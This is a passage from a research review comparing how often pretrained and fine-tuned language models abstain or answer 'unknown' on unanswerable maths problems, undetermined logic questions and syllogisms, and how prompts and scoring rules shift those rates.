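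Nearly all of the 600 UMWP questions must be unanswerable, although half of the full dataset is answerable. In a different training run that included some unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B learned to refuse 81% of the 600 questions and still solved 88% of GSM8K, the source of most of UMWP's answerable problems. If half of the 600 were answerable, a model that solves 88% of such problems could refuse at most about 56% of the set.

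The wording of the invitation to abstain may have kept abstention rates down. It lets a model refuse if the model doesn't know the answer, but it doesn't mention missing information. If a model assumes 18 numbers on the blackboard and works out that the erased number is 37, it has an answer and so doesn't meet the condition for refusing.

Formatting could also have lowered the two base models' refusal rates. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models did about 60% better on maths with no template than with one, so a template can greatly lower their scores even on ordinary problems. Under Shi and colleagues' rule, a response without a box can't count as a refusal. If a base model leaves out the box 30% of the time, its measured refusal rate can't exceed 70%, however often its responses point out the missing information.

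All four models started with similarly low abstention rates, even though two were instruction-tuned, which suggests that a lack of instruction tuning is not the main cause. It is also unclear whether the few refusals were prompted by missing information, because the paper reports how many answerable problems the models solved but not how often they refused them (the false abstention rate).

### Llama 3.1, without an invitation

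Kirichenko and colleagues used chat templates only for instruction-tuned models, so the base versions of Llama 3.1 received each question as plain text. Averaged over all datasets, the 8B model abstained on 44% of the questions that called for abstention and the 70B model on 49%. Their accuracy on answerable questions was 42% and 50%, the two lowest scores among the 20 models in the study. Their abstention rates were similar to those of two models fine-tuned for reasoning, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which abstained on 43% and 46%.

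We can infer almost nothing about maths from the average, because only three of the 20 datasets are maths. If each dataset counts equally, the 8B model could have reached 44% by never abstaining on maths and averaging 52% on the other 17 datasets, or by always abstaining on maths and averaging 34% on the others. Either is possible, given that the other datasets include unsolved scientific questions, moral dilemmas and requests for facts that change over time.

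Kirichenko and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model abstained on 91% of GSM8K-Abstain and on 70% of MMLU-Math-Abstain, which they made in the same way from multiple-choice exam questions. The 91% reflects how easy it is to notice that the whole context is missing. Among the models they tested, those with higher accuracy on GSM8K-Abstain also tended to abstain more on it. If this pattern extends to base models, the 8B base model probably abstains on well under 91%, but these results aren't enough to calculate its rate.

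The open-ended maths questions did not invite these models to abstain, so any abstentions were spontaneous. The multiple-choice questions discourage abstention. One asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, gives no information about the ladder, and lists four speeds but no option such as "cannot be determined". Some prompts outside maths come closer to inviting abstention. For example, the prompt for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, tells the model to use only the information in the passage.

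Errors by the judge probably don't explain most of the 44%. On responses from assistant models, the judge caught 83% of abstentions and wrongly flagged about 9% of everything else. If it made errors at the same rates on base-model text, the true rate would be

(0.44 − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09) ≈ 0.47

which is slightly higher than the measured one. The judge may well do worse on base-model text, which wanders more, and its prompt includes the correct label. But to produce 44% from a model that never abstains, it would have to flag 44% of the model's responses by mistake. This seems too high, so a good part of the 44% is probably real, at least under the benchmark's broad definition of abstention.

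The 8B base model's 44% abstention rate shows that it abstained selectively only if its rate on answerable questions was lower. Kirichenko and colleagues report precision close to 1 on most datasets, meaning that nearly all abstentions came on questions that called for them, but that result is for finished models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 Instruct. In a dataset with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, a precision of 0.95 would imply that the 8B model wrongly abstained on only 2% of answerable questions. A precision of 0.6 would imply 29%, and much of the 44% would then have little to do with missing information.

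### What fine-tuning does to the Llama rates

The Allen Institute for AI built the Tülu 3 models from the same two base models and released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues can follow the averages from pretraining onwards. Meta's own Instruct models start from the same base models but use different post-training.

| Checkpoint | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
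|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the 8B model far more accurate but barely changed its average abstention rate. Over the course of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, abstention tended to increase in most categories of question. But on questions with an underspecified context, the category closest to underdetermined problems, it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. A rate near zero can't fall sharply, so the judge must have counted abstentions by the 8B base model on a substantial share of these questions. This is better evidence that a base model abstains when information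 is missing than anything else in the study, including the overall 44%.

Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that Tülu's fine-tuning data contains too few prompts with an underspecified context. A model trained on thousands of instructions that all have satisfactory answers could learn to answer every time. The data did include training examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, and these may have raised the Tülu models' scores in other categories.

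Another possibility is that fine-tuning mostly made the model less likely to drift into unrelated text. If a base model drifts into a forum thread where somebody is unsure, the judge may count that as an abstention. If this explains the results, the judge should also have flagged many of the base model's responses to answerable questions, and precision should have risen with fine-tuning. The paper's text instead describes a fall in precision, but on questions about facts that have since changed, so this doesn't settle the matter for maths.

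It is also unclear how far the drop extends to maths. Kirichenko and colleagues list the maths datasets under underspecified context, but report them separately from that category in at least one set of results.

### Why the studies differ so much

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In Shi and colleagues' tests, its average refusal rate before reinforcement learning was at most about 0.2, with permission to refuse. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, its average was 0.66, mostly without permission. Because the model was the same, the gap must come from the questions, the prompts or the scoring.

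The questions explain some of the difference. SUM hides missing information inside competition problems, while GSM8K-Abstain deletes everything except the final question. But a comparison outside maths shows that the questions don't explain all of it. Kirichenko and colleagues left SelfAware out of their benchmark because its questions aren't labelled by type, and they expected results similar to those on a dataset they did include. On that dataset's questions with unknown answers, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained 79% of the time. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the average refusal rate across three sets was 0.2, so the model refused at most 60% of the time on SelfAware, and only if it refused nothing in maths. The difference is therefore about 20 percentage points or more even on similar questions.

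The scoring rules could easily produce a gap of that size. A response that points out the missing information in its own words, or states an assumption and then gives a number, can count as an abstention for Kirichenko and colleagues but not for Shi and colleagues. The prompt adds to the difference for base models, because Shi and colleagues required a specific phrase in a specific format from models with no instruction tuning, while Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any text that followed the question.

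Both studies use UMWP, so a researcher could measure these effects separately by running Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same UMWP problems, with and without the "I don't know" instruction, and scoring every response by both rules. This would take four sets of responses and no new data.

The two sets of rates measure different things. Shi and colleagues' rates indicate how often a Qwen2.5 base model writes a particular phrase when a prompt permits it. They don't show how often the model would point out missing information in its own words. Kirichenko and colleagues come closer to measuring spontaneous abstention, but their averages mostly cover subjects other than maths, and they count a caveat as abstention. A reasonable guess is that Llama 3.1 base models react quite often when a maths question's whole context is missing, and much less often when an otherwise normal problem is missing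 one number. Neither study directly tests the second half of that guess.

### The first LLaMA models

The original UMWP study is older, but it is the only one of the three that tested base models on maths alone. Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA and Llama 2 at temperature 0.7 with three prompts. The direct prompt, the only one that measures spontaneous abstention, contained just the question. The second told the model to end with "Thus, this problem cannot be answered" if information was missing, and the third showed eight solved examples, four of them unanswerable.

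With all three prompts, larger LLaMA models had higher F1 scores. The chat versions of Llama 2 scored substantially higher than the base versions at 7B, 13B and 70B, and the 13B chat model scored about as high as the 65B base LLaMA model. F1 scores don't give the abstention rate on unanswerable problems, but the formula for F1 implies that this rate is at least F1 / (2 − F1). GPT-4 had the highest score with the instruction prompt, 85.24%, so it must have abstained on at least 74% of the unanswerable problems. A base model with an F1 of 20% would have abstained on at least 11%.

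The check of the scoring rule provides some indirect evidence of spontaneous abstention. The kappa of 0.702 for Llama-7b came from the direct prompt, and it would have been zero or undefined if either the phrase-matching rule or the annotators had found no abstentions. So this base model, released in early 2023, sometimes wrote that a problem had no answer when nothing in the prompt suggested it. The kappa doesn't show how many such responses there were, and some may have been false abstentions, since the sample of 520 questions included answerable ones.

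The effect of size looks weaker in newer base models. The average abstention rate of Llama 3.1 base rose only from 0.44 at 8B parameters to 0.49 at 70B, and the Instruct models showed no consistent trend. F1 scores and abstention rates are too different for a firm conclusion. The two results would be compatible if larger LLaMA models mainly made fewer false abstentions, because that would raise their F1 scores without increasing their abstention rate.

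### Measurements on newer models

Several studies of newer model families tested later checkpoints or used other kinds of question, although their model names or labels make them look relevant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested the released reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, not the pretrained versions, which Qwen publishes separately with "Base" in their names. It used 284 unanswerable problems from SUM and 300 from UMWP, with an "I don't know" instruction.

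*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports results for Qwen 3 (4B) in a row labelled "Base (JSON)". The other rows are reward schemes, so "Base" probably means the model before reinforcement learning, which could be the post-trained release. Two language-model judges agreed that about 3.1% of the responses abstained and about 2.4% implied that the problem had no answer. The training problems came from DeepMath-103K, whose problems have checkable answers. If the test problems also have answers, the 3.1% is a false abstention rate. Consistent with this, the share of responses implying that there was no answer rose from 1.6% on easy problems to 3.3% on hard ones. The model would then have to abstain on clearly more than 3% of underdetermined problems to show that it can detect missing information.

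In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, from supervised fine-tuning onwards on 1,000 factual questions that have answers. The prompt stated a scoring rule that rewarded abstention when the model was less than 75% likely to be right. The OLMo 3 checkpoints abstained on 48% to 70% of the questions, compared with 5% or 6% for the Tülu 3 checkpoints. Because fine-tuned models can differ this much on the same questions, it is hard to use a fine-tuned checkpoint as a stand-in for its base model, even one from the first stage after pretraining.

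### What the models write instead

The simplest way for a model to answer an underdetermined problem is to make up the missing quantity. Sun and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model rather than a base model. Zoe has 42 bottles of water, drinks some of them and buys 30 more. The model writes "Let's say she drank half of them", subtracts 21, adds 30 and answers that Zoe has 51 bottles, though any number from 30 to 71 fits the problem.

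In other examples, the model makes an assumption without stating it. GPT-4 treated a discount of "more than $8" per shirt as exactly $8 and calculated the shop's takings from that. In another problem, Rachel has two colouring books, with 23 and 32 pictures, and has coloured 10 pictures altogether. Asked how many remain in the first book, Claude-1 assumed that all 10 were in that book and answered 13, though any number from 13 to 23 is possible. Such assumptions are harder to catch than the one in the Zoe example because every step looks like ordinary arithmetic.

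Reasoning models sometimes notice that information is missing and make it up anyway. In the ladder problem, s1.1 32B wrote that the ladder's length was missing. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the options and chose one of the four speeds. A base model could also invent the missing sentence, write it as though it were part of the problem and then solve the completed version, which an assistant would rarely do.

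Models may fill in some of the missing information from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models only the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and checked whether they still gave the original answer. Qwen3-8B-Base was right on 67.2% of the full problems, 38.8% with the first 80% of the text, 20.6% with the first 60%, and 11.0% (55 problems) with the first 40%. Some of the shortened problems may still be solvable, and the model could guess some small whole-number answers by luck. But the first 40% of a competition problem rarely contains the question, so at least some of those 55 answers probably came from memory.

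A model that recalls the missing condition is still confabulating, since the stated information doesn't support its answer. But because of this recall, abstention rates on edited versions of well-known problems could underestimate how often a base model abstains on new ones. Researchers can test for this by comparing the model's answer to each edited problem with the answer to the original. If they match much more often than chance would predict, the model is probably completing problems it has seen before.

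## How often do base models answer "unknown" when no logical conclusion follows?

Many logic datasets include "unknown" as a correct label that a program can verify, and in this respect they are better suited to measuring abstention than edited maths problems. But prompts usually list the label or show it in an example, so the results mostly concern abstention that the prompt invites. The results are also mixed. A pretrained model from 2022 chose "unknown" too often when its prompt contained worked examples of it, while pretrained models from 2023 almost never concluded that nothing follows from a syllogism.

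### Why "unknown" takes more work than "true" or "false"

ProofWriter, a dataset from 2021, consists of computer-generated facts and rules in simple English. Each problem asks whether a statement follows from them, and the answer is "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". Here is a small problem in the same style:

- **Facts:** Anne is cold. Anne is round. Bob is kind. Bob is round.
- **Rule 1:** Cold, round people are white.
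- **Rule 2:** Kind, young people are white.
- **Rule 3:** White people are quiet.
- **Rule 4:** Rough people are not quiet.

Anne is cold and round, so she is white by rule 1 and quiet by rule 3. This completes the proof without rules 2 and 4.

Is Bob quiet? This takes longer:

1. Only rule 3 leads to "quiet", so Bob would have to be white.
2. Rule 1 would make him white if he were cold and round. He is round, but no fact or rule makes him cold.
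3. Rule 2 would make him white if he were kind and young. He is kind, but nothing makes him young.
4. Only rule 4 leads to "not quiet", and nothing makes Bob rough.

Every possible line of search has failed, so the answer is "unknown". Someone who stopped after step 2 would give the same answer, but only by luck. If the facts had included "Bob is young", rule 2 would have completed a proof.

The alternative is to describe two situations that fit all the facts and rules but differ on whether Bob is quiet. In one, Bob is kind and round and has no other property. In the other, he is also quiet. Neither situation breaks a rule, so the statement is underdetermined. This argument is short, but unlike a proof, it requires inventing situations instead of applying rules.

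The search grows quickly with depth. Suppose that two rules lead to every goal and that each rule has one condition. A proof with five steps is then a single chain of five rules. Ruling out every such proof means checking up to 2⁵ = 32 chains, and showing that the negation doesn't follow either can take as many again. (Some chains may share steps, which reduces the work.)

A correct "unknown" is also weaker evidence of reasoning than a correct "proved", because a reader can check every step of a proof that the model writes out. A model can correctly answer "this cannot be proved or disproved" whether it searched thoroughly, tried one rule or tried nothing.

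### ProofWriter with worked examples

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *LAMBADA*, tested PaLM 540B, a Google model that had only been pretrained, on 1,000 ProofWriter problems. One of their methods was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains solved examples with the reasoning written out. The reasoning for "proved" and "disproved" is the proof, but they point out that "unknown" has no natural chain of thought. They added examples explaining that no combination of the facts and rules proves or disproves the statement, so the prompt showed the model that it could abstain.

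Chain-of-thought prompting did well even on long proofs when all the problems labelled "unknown" were left out. With those problems included, it did much worse than the paper's own method, which was 44% more accurate in relative terms on the part of the dataset with the longest proofs. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, chain-of-thought prompting can have been right on at most 69% of the problems in that part.

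Kazemi and colleagues found that PaLM tended to err by answering "unknown" when a statement had a proof or a disproof, rather than by inventing proofs for undetermined statements. The examples in the prompt may explain this, because the explanation for "unknown" is much the same each time. A model can copy it without searching, whereas a proof needs the right rules in the right order. If so, the prompt raised both the abstention rate and the false abstention rate.

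They saw a similar lean in Selection-Inference, a method in which the model repeatedly picks some facts and rules and derives something new from them. When this method wrongly answered "unknown" at the greatest depth, it did so because it had used up its five attempts, often by repeating itself. The five derived facts were all different in only 29% of these failures, and in 7% they were all the same.

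PaLM also invented premises. Kazemi and colleagues read 50 of its chain-of-thought responses that had correctly answered "proved" or "disproved", and found a valid proof in only 28%. In 48%, the main error was a made-up fact or rule. For example, when asked to decide whether a bear likes a cow, PaLM wrote that this was one of the given facts, although it wasn't. On an undetermined problem, inventing premises would lead PaLM to "prove" something that doesn't follow, much as models make up missing quantities in maths problems.

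In LAMBADA, the researchers' own method, an ordinary program runs the search. It works backwards from the statement, as in the example about Bob, and uses PaLM only for small steps, such as finding the rules that lead to a given goal. If the program finds no proof or disproof within a fixed depth, it returns "unknown". That answer can be wrong if the limit is too low, since a statement that looks undetermined at depth 0 may have a proof at depth 3.

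PaLM 540B was good at most of the small steps. It checked a statement against the listed facts with 94% accuracy when it could pick one fact, and almost perfectly when it could pick two. Finding the applicable rules was its weakest step. These results suggest that its trouble with "unknown" came more from organising a whole search within one response than from comparing individual sentences. PaLM 62B was much worse at checking facts and finding rules, and PaLM 8B was close to random guessing on some steps. Today's models of that size are far more capable, so we can't infer their performance from those results.

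### FOLIO and the lean towards "True"

People wrote the stories in *FOLIO*, which are more varied than ProofWriter's and often draw on Wikipedia. In the original 2022 paper, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the dataset and prompted larger ones with eight solved examples. They published confusion matrices for one fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-large, and one prompted model, OpenAI's Codex (code-davinci-002). These matrices count how often a model gives each label to problems of each type. The paper does not state whether Codex had any training after pretraining, so its results are uncertain evidence about base models.

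Both models chose "True" more often than the other labels and were most accurate on conclusions that were true. Codex was right on 56.04% of all conclusions but only 36.91% of those labelled "False" or "Unknown". Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, count 460 true, 351 false and 393 unknown conclusions in a later release of the dataset. If the original test set had about the same mix, Codex was right on roughly 87% of the true conclusions.

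The 36.91% combines two labels, so Codex could have correctly labelled anywhere from none to 70% of the undetermined conclusions. The figure shows a lean towards "True", but it doesn't measure how often the model answered "unknown" when it should have.

One printed example shows how such an error can arise. The premises are that butterflies have thin antennae, that a moth is not a butterfly, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The model answered "True" when asked whether *Cerura vinula* lacks thin antennae. The premises neither prove nor disprove this, because none of them restricts thin antennae to butterflies. The model may have treated thin antennae as unique to butterflies, which is how many people would read those sentences in a nature guide. A later edition of *FOLIO* prints the same answers but attributes them to GPT-4, so it is unclear which model made this mistake.

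In another example, the model made the opposite error, answering "Unknown" when the premises disproved the conclusion. A chain of premises about work and promotion implies that James is not good at time management, so the conclusion "James exercises every week and is good at time management" is false whether or not he exercises. The premises don't establish whether he exercises, and a reader who considers only that half of the conclusion will answer "Unknown" without noticing that the other half makes it false.

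The open models in the study, GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT, are clearer cases because their developers had only pretrained them. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.77%, OPT-66B 40.53% and OPT-13B 30.75%. Always answering "True" would score about 38% with the label mix of the later release. The test set has only 227 conclusions, so none of these models clearly did better than that. Even a high rate of "Unknown" from such a model would be weak evidence that it can recognise an undetermined conclusion.

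### What happens when proofs get longer

*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest numbers on depth. In its dataset, animals play a board game under rules that can conflict, and a list of preferences determines which rule takes precedence. The model also has to supply some necessary knowledge that the text leaves out, such as the fact that Montreal is in Canada.

In one problem, a frog builds a power plant if it has more money than a lion and a dog combined. The lion has 48 dollars, the dog has 3 and the frog has 81, so the frog builds the plant. If the frog has only 50 dollars, the rule no longer applies and nothing else shows whether it builds the plant, so the answer becomes "unknown". The researchers created all their "unknown" problems by making small changes of this kind to problems that had a proof, and a program confirmed the new label.

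They tested several kinds of model:

- **Pretrained only:** PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, with three solved examples in the prompt, one for each label.
- **Instruction-tuned:** FLAN-PaLM 540B, with the same kind of prompt.
- **Prompt-tuned:** PaLM 62B with its weights frozen. Training adjusted only a "soft prompt", a sequence of 100 learned vectors placed before the text.
- **Fine-tuned:** BERT-large and T5, both trained on the task itself.

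The well-known figures come from the prompt-tuned model. Each test set had 1,000 problems divided equally among the three labels. On problems labelled "unknown", the model answered "unknown" 268 times (about 80%) when proofs took one step, but only twice (about 0.6%) when they took two. The model kept its pretrained weights, but its soft prompt was trained on problems with all three labels, so these figures don't show what PaLM would do with an ordinary prompt. If anything, one would expect this training to make "unknown" more common.

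Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the model cannot check every possible proof once the search space grows, so it starts on one that might reach a conclusion. The way they made the problems suggests a related explanation. At depth 1, a change that breaks the proof is right next to the question, and a model can detect that no rule applies. At depth 2, the break may be one step further back, so the rule nearest the question still looks usable. A model that begins with that rule has already started writing a proof when it reaches the gap.

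Neither explanation fully accounts for a fall to almost zero. A third of the training problems were labelled "unknown", so a model that couldn't tell the three types apart could still have guessed "unknown" about a third of the time. At depth 2, this model almost never used that label. Some of the fall may be peculiar to one tuning run, but Kazemi and colleagues report the same tendency generally in the models they tuned on written proofs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

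The dataset also lets us test the search explanation on problems that do have an answer. Suppose one rule implies that the frog builds and a conflicting rule implies that it doesn't. If the first rule has priority, the model can ignore the conflicting one. If the conflicting rule has priority, the model must show that at least one of that rule's conditions can't be proved, which requires a small failed search inside the proof. The models did better when most conflicts were of the easier kind, as one would expect if showing that something can't be proved is difficult in itself, but the difference was small.

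The models still did poorly when the "unknown" problems were removed, and their results on the remaining two labels followed much the same pattern. The few-shot PaLM models struggled at every depth and were particularly bad at resolving conflicts, so their errors on this dataset do not measure abstention alone.

### Syllogisms

Syllogisms avoid most of these complications. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 support a conclusion. For the other 37, such as "Some artists are bakers" and "Some bakers are chemists", the correct response is "nothing follows".

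Two situations prove this for the artists and chemists. In the first, the only person is an artist, a baker and a chemist. This rules out "no artists are chemists", "some artists are not chemists" and the same two statements with the terms reversed. In the second, there are two people. One is an artist and a baker, and the other is a baker and a chemist. This rules out every conclusion with "all" or "some are". None of the eight possible conclusions is true in both situations.

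In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues tested four sizes of PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, on all 64 types of syllogism. The models had only been pretrained. Each type appeared with 30 sets of words, chosen so that background knowledge would not help, which gives 1,110 problems where nothing follows. In the prompt, the researchers listed the possible conclusions in random order and told the model to think step by step. People in the comparison experiment chose from the eight conclusions and "nothing follows". Assuming the models had the same nine options, this was invited abstention.

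The models were right on close to 0% of these problems. Random guessing among the nine options would pick "nothing follows" about 11% of the time, so something about the models or the prompt steered them away from that response.

People are also reluctant to answer that nothing follows, but they give that answer far more often than the models. Eisape and colleagues used data from 139 participants who had answered every type of syllogism after a short training phase. The participants' reluctance shows even in problems that have a valid conclusion. From "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists", people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow, rather than answering "nothing follows". They give the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, only 3% of the time.

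The Mental Models theory, an influential psychological account, explains why people are reluctant to answer "nothing follows." In this account, a person imagines a small situation that fits the premises, such as three artists who are all bakers, and reads a conclusion off it. The person reaches "nothing follows" only after looking for counterexamples and finding that every candidate conclusion fails, so someone who stops early gives a definite answer. The theory might apply loosely to language models, but a model can also avoid "nothing follows" simply because that phrase seldom comes after "therefore" in its training text.

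The paper's main result, that the larger PaLM 2 models are more logical than people, is based only on the 27 types with a valid conclusion, where the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%. This comparison leaves out the 37 types for which the correct answer is "nothing follows", a response the models avoid. A model that got 75% of the 27 right and none of the 37 would be right on only about 32% of all 64 types, while a program that always printed "nothing follows" would be right on 58%. Avoiding that response may even raise the models' scores on the 27 types a little, because it is always wrong there.

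Several details of the method could have made abstention look rarer than it was:

- **Only the most common response counted.** The researchers drew 30 samples per problem and took the conclusion with the highest estimated probability. Suppose "nothing follows" appeared in 8 samples and "some artists are chemists" in 12. The recorded answer would be "some artists are chemists", even though the model had abstained in more than a quarter of its samples.
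- **The wording had to match.** They discarded samples that didn't contain one of the listed conclusions, so "we can't conclude anything about the artists" would not count as an abstention.
- **Responses could have at most 75 tokens.** This leaves room for one line of reasoning but hardly for a search through eight conclusions. A response cut off before it reached "nothing follows" would also be discarded.
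- **The temperature was 0.5,** which makes uncommon responses rarer still.

The close-to-0% figure therefore shows that "nothing follows" was almost never the models' top-ranked answer. They could still sample it more often than that, and how often they sample it is what matters for reinforcement learning. Eisape and colleagues also report that the models' failure to answer "nothing follows" was particularly severe with step-by-step prompting, and that a different format can elicit that answer. They repeated the experiment with three sizes of Llama 2 but considered those results preliminary because they hadn't been able to adjust the method to those models.

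### Comparing the results

| Source | Model and training | How the prompt treated abstention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues, *LAMBADA* | PaLM 540B, pretrained only | Showed worked examples of "unknown" | Leaned towards "unknown", even when a proof existed |
| *FOLIO* | Codex, training after pretraining unclear | Eight solved examples | Leaned towards "True" |
| Kazemi and colleagues, *BoardgameQA* | PaLM 62B, frozen weights with a trained soft prompt | Training included "unknown" | About 80% at depth 1, about 0.6% at depth 2 |
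| *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* | PaLM 2, pretrained only | Probably one of nine listed options | Close to 0% |

Among models that had only been pretrained, PaLM 2 answered "unknown" less often on syllogisms than PaLM did on ProofWriter. PaLM 2 is the newer model and its problems were shorter, so neither weaker ability nor longer proofs can explain the gap. The more obvious difference is that PaLM was given worked examples that ended in "unknown", with an explanation to copy, and PaLM 2 was given none. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples, but it does cast doubt on whether either result reflects a fixed tendency of pretrained models.

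None of these studies reports how often a base model released since 2023 answers "unknown" on undetermined logic problems. Abi Akl and colleagues use FOLIO with its three labels, but they fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5 and prompted three small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Their prompts told the models to answer "U" if the conclusion was unknown. They report F1 scores over all three labels, which don't give the abstention rate on undetermined conclusions.

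It would be fairly easy to measure this for a model such as Qwen3-8B-Base, because a rule-based problem can serve as its own control. In the example above, adding "Bob is young" makes "Bob is quiet" provable without changing the rest of the text. A researcher could generate several hundred such pairs at each depth from one to five and sample the model's answers to both versions, with and without "unknown" as an option. If the model distinguishes the two versions at depth 1 but not at depth 3, the search explanation becomes much more plausible for base models.

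## How much does the prompt change the rate?

PaLM leaned towards "unknown" after seeing worked examples with that answer, while PaLM 2 almost never chose "nothing follows" from a list. Experiments that keep the model and the questions fixed isolate the effect of the prompt. In instruction-tuned models, adding one sentence raised the average abstention rate on factual questions from 4% to 54%. There is much less evidence for base models, but they also seem to abstain more when the prompt invites them to, at least when they can follow the format.

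### One problem in six formats

Suppose Lena buys 4 notebooks and a pen for 11 euros altogether, and we want to know the price of the pen. The pen costs 3 euros if a notebook costs 2, and 7 euros if a notebook costs 1, so the problem is underdetermined. Here it is in six formats, from the weakest invitation to abstain to the strongest:

| Format | Prompt | What the abstention rate measures |
|---|---|---|
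| Bare text | Lena buys 4 notebooks and a pen for 11 euros altogether. How much does the pen cost? | How often the continuation points out the gap, among everything that can follow an exercise |
| Question and answer | "Q:", the problem, then "A:" | How often the model points out the gap where the layout calls for an answer |
| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the problem, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn | How often the model points out the gap when writing an assistant's reply |
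| Permission | The problem, then: If you do not know the answer, say "I don't know". | How often the model uses a reply that the prompt supplies |
| Listed option | The problem, then: Choose one of 2 euros, 3 euros, 5 euros, unknown. | How often the model prefers one label to the others |
| Worked examples | A solved problem, a similar problem with the answer "This can't be determined", then Lena's problem | How often the model continues a pattern in which some answers abstain |

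Abstention is spontaneous in the first three formats, as long as nothing else in the prompt mentions it, and invited in the last three. The order describes the prompts and doesn't predict the abstention rates. For example, PaLM 2 rarely chose "nothing follows" when it was an option.

Researchers often combine formats. A prompt that lists abstention as an option usually also includes an instruction about when to choose it, and a chat template may include a system message (general instructions placed before the user's question) that permits abstention. Readers therefore need the full prompt to know which kind of abstention a study measured.

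The answerable version of the problem, used to measure false abstention, gives the price of each notebook as 2 euros, so the pen costs 3 euros.

### Permission in a single sentence

Moon provides the clearest measurements of how much one sentence in the prompt can change the abstention rate, although its questions were factual and had answers. The main results cover 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all at least instruction-tuned, on the same 500 questions. With no instruction about abstaining, the models abstained on 4% of the questions on average. Adding "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 54%, and telling them instead to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer raised it to 55%.

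The effect varies widely between models, which the averages do not show. The first sentence raised abstention from 2% to 23% in the final Tülu 3 checkpoint and from 1% to 81% in the final OLMo 2 checkpoint, although the two models have nearly the same post-training recipe. There is therefore no standard correction for estimating how often a model abstains spontaneously from how often it abstains when invited to.

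Moon also combined the "I abstain" sentence with a scoring rule that made abstention worthwhile whenever the model's chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, models abstained 20% of the time with the rule alone and 91% of the time with the sentence added. With the sentence in place, the threshold itself had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a model that followed the rule should abstain more as the threshold rises.

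The models' lack of knowledge could justify abstaining on about half of these questions, but abstaining on 91% is harder to defend. When told never to abstain, the models answered about 47% correctly on average. Even if their abstentions covered all of the 53% that they would have got wrong, the remaining 38 percentage points must have fallen on questions that they would have got right, or about four fifths of those they could answer.

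Small changes in wording also affected the rate. The original 75% rule gave an abstention rate of 20%, and three other versions of it gave 24%, 35% and 10%. The two versions with higher rates than the original supplied the reply "I don't know", while the third only told the model to abstain. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the original rule's rate fell to 9%, though that request has nothing to do with abstaining.

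Shi and colleagues' maths instruction resembles Moon's "I don't know" sentence, but their four starting checkpoints refused at most about 20% of the time on average. Their stricter scoring could explain some of the difference from Moon's results. The condition "if you do not know" also fits a question about a forgotten fact better than a maths problem with a missing price.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested an instruction that does mention missing information. Their system prompt told models to respond "I don't know" when there wasn't enough evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified. It also told them not to pick from a list of answers unless the question gave enough information. The prompt raised abstention in both standard and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so the extra abstentions were mostly on questions where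 abstaining was correct. It also contains many other instructions, including some about stereotypes and the date of the model's knowledge, so we can't attribute the gain to any one sentence. These results are for finished assistants and reasoning models, and a base model might treat the same prompt as a document to continue.

### "Unknown" as a listed option

Ling and colleagues, whose experiment produced the 34.5% figure cited earlier, tested the fifth format in detail. They took 500 questions from *FOLIO* and 500 from FLD, a computer-generated logic dataset with proofs of up to 20 steps. Half of the conclusions in each set were true and half were false. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a label. They were tested first with only "True" and "False" as options, and then with "Unknown" added ("Uncertain" for *FOLIO*).

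| Model | Questions | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with it | Chose the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

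On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. If each model had chosen "Unknown" on random questions and otherwise kept its answers, accuracy would have fallen by about 26 points. The models therefore abstained somewhat more on questions they would have got wrong. They also abstained more when proofs were longer, although the abstention rate sometimes exceeded 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

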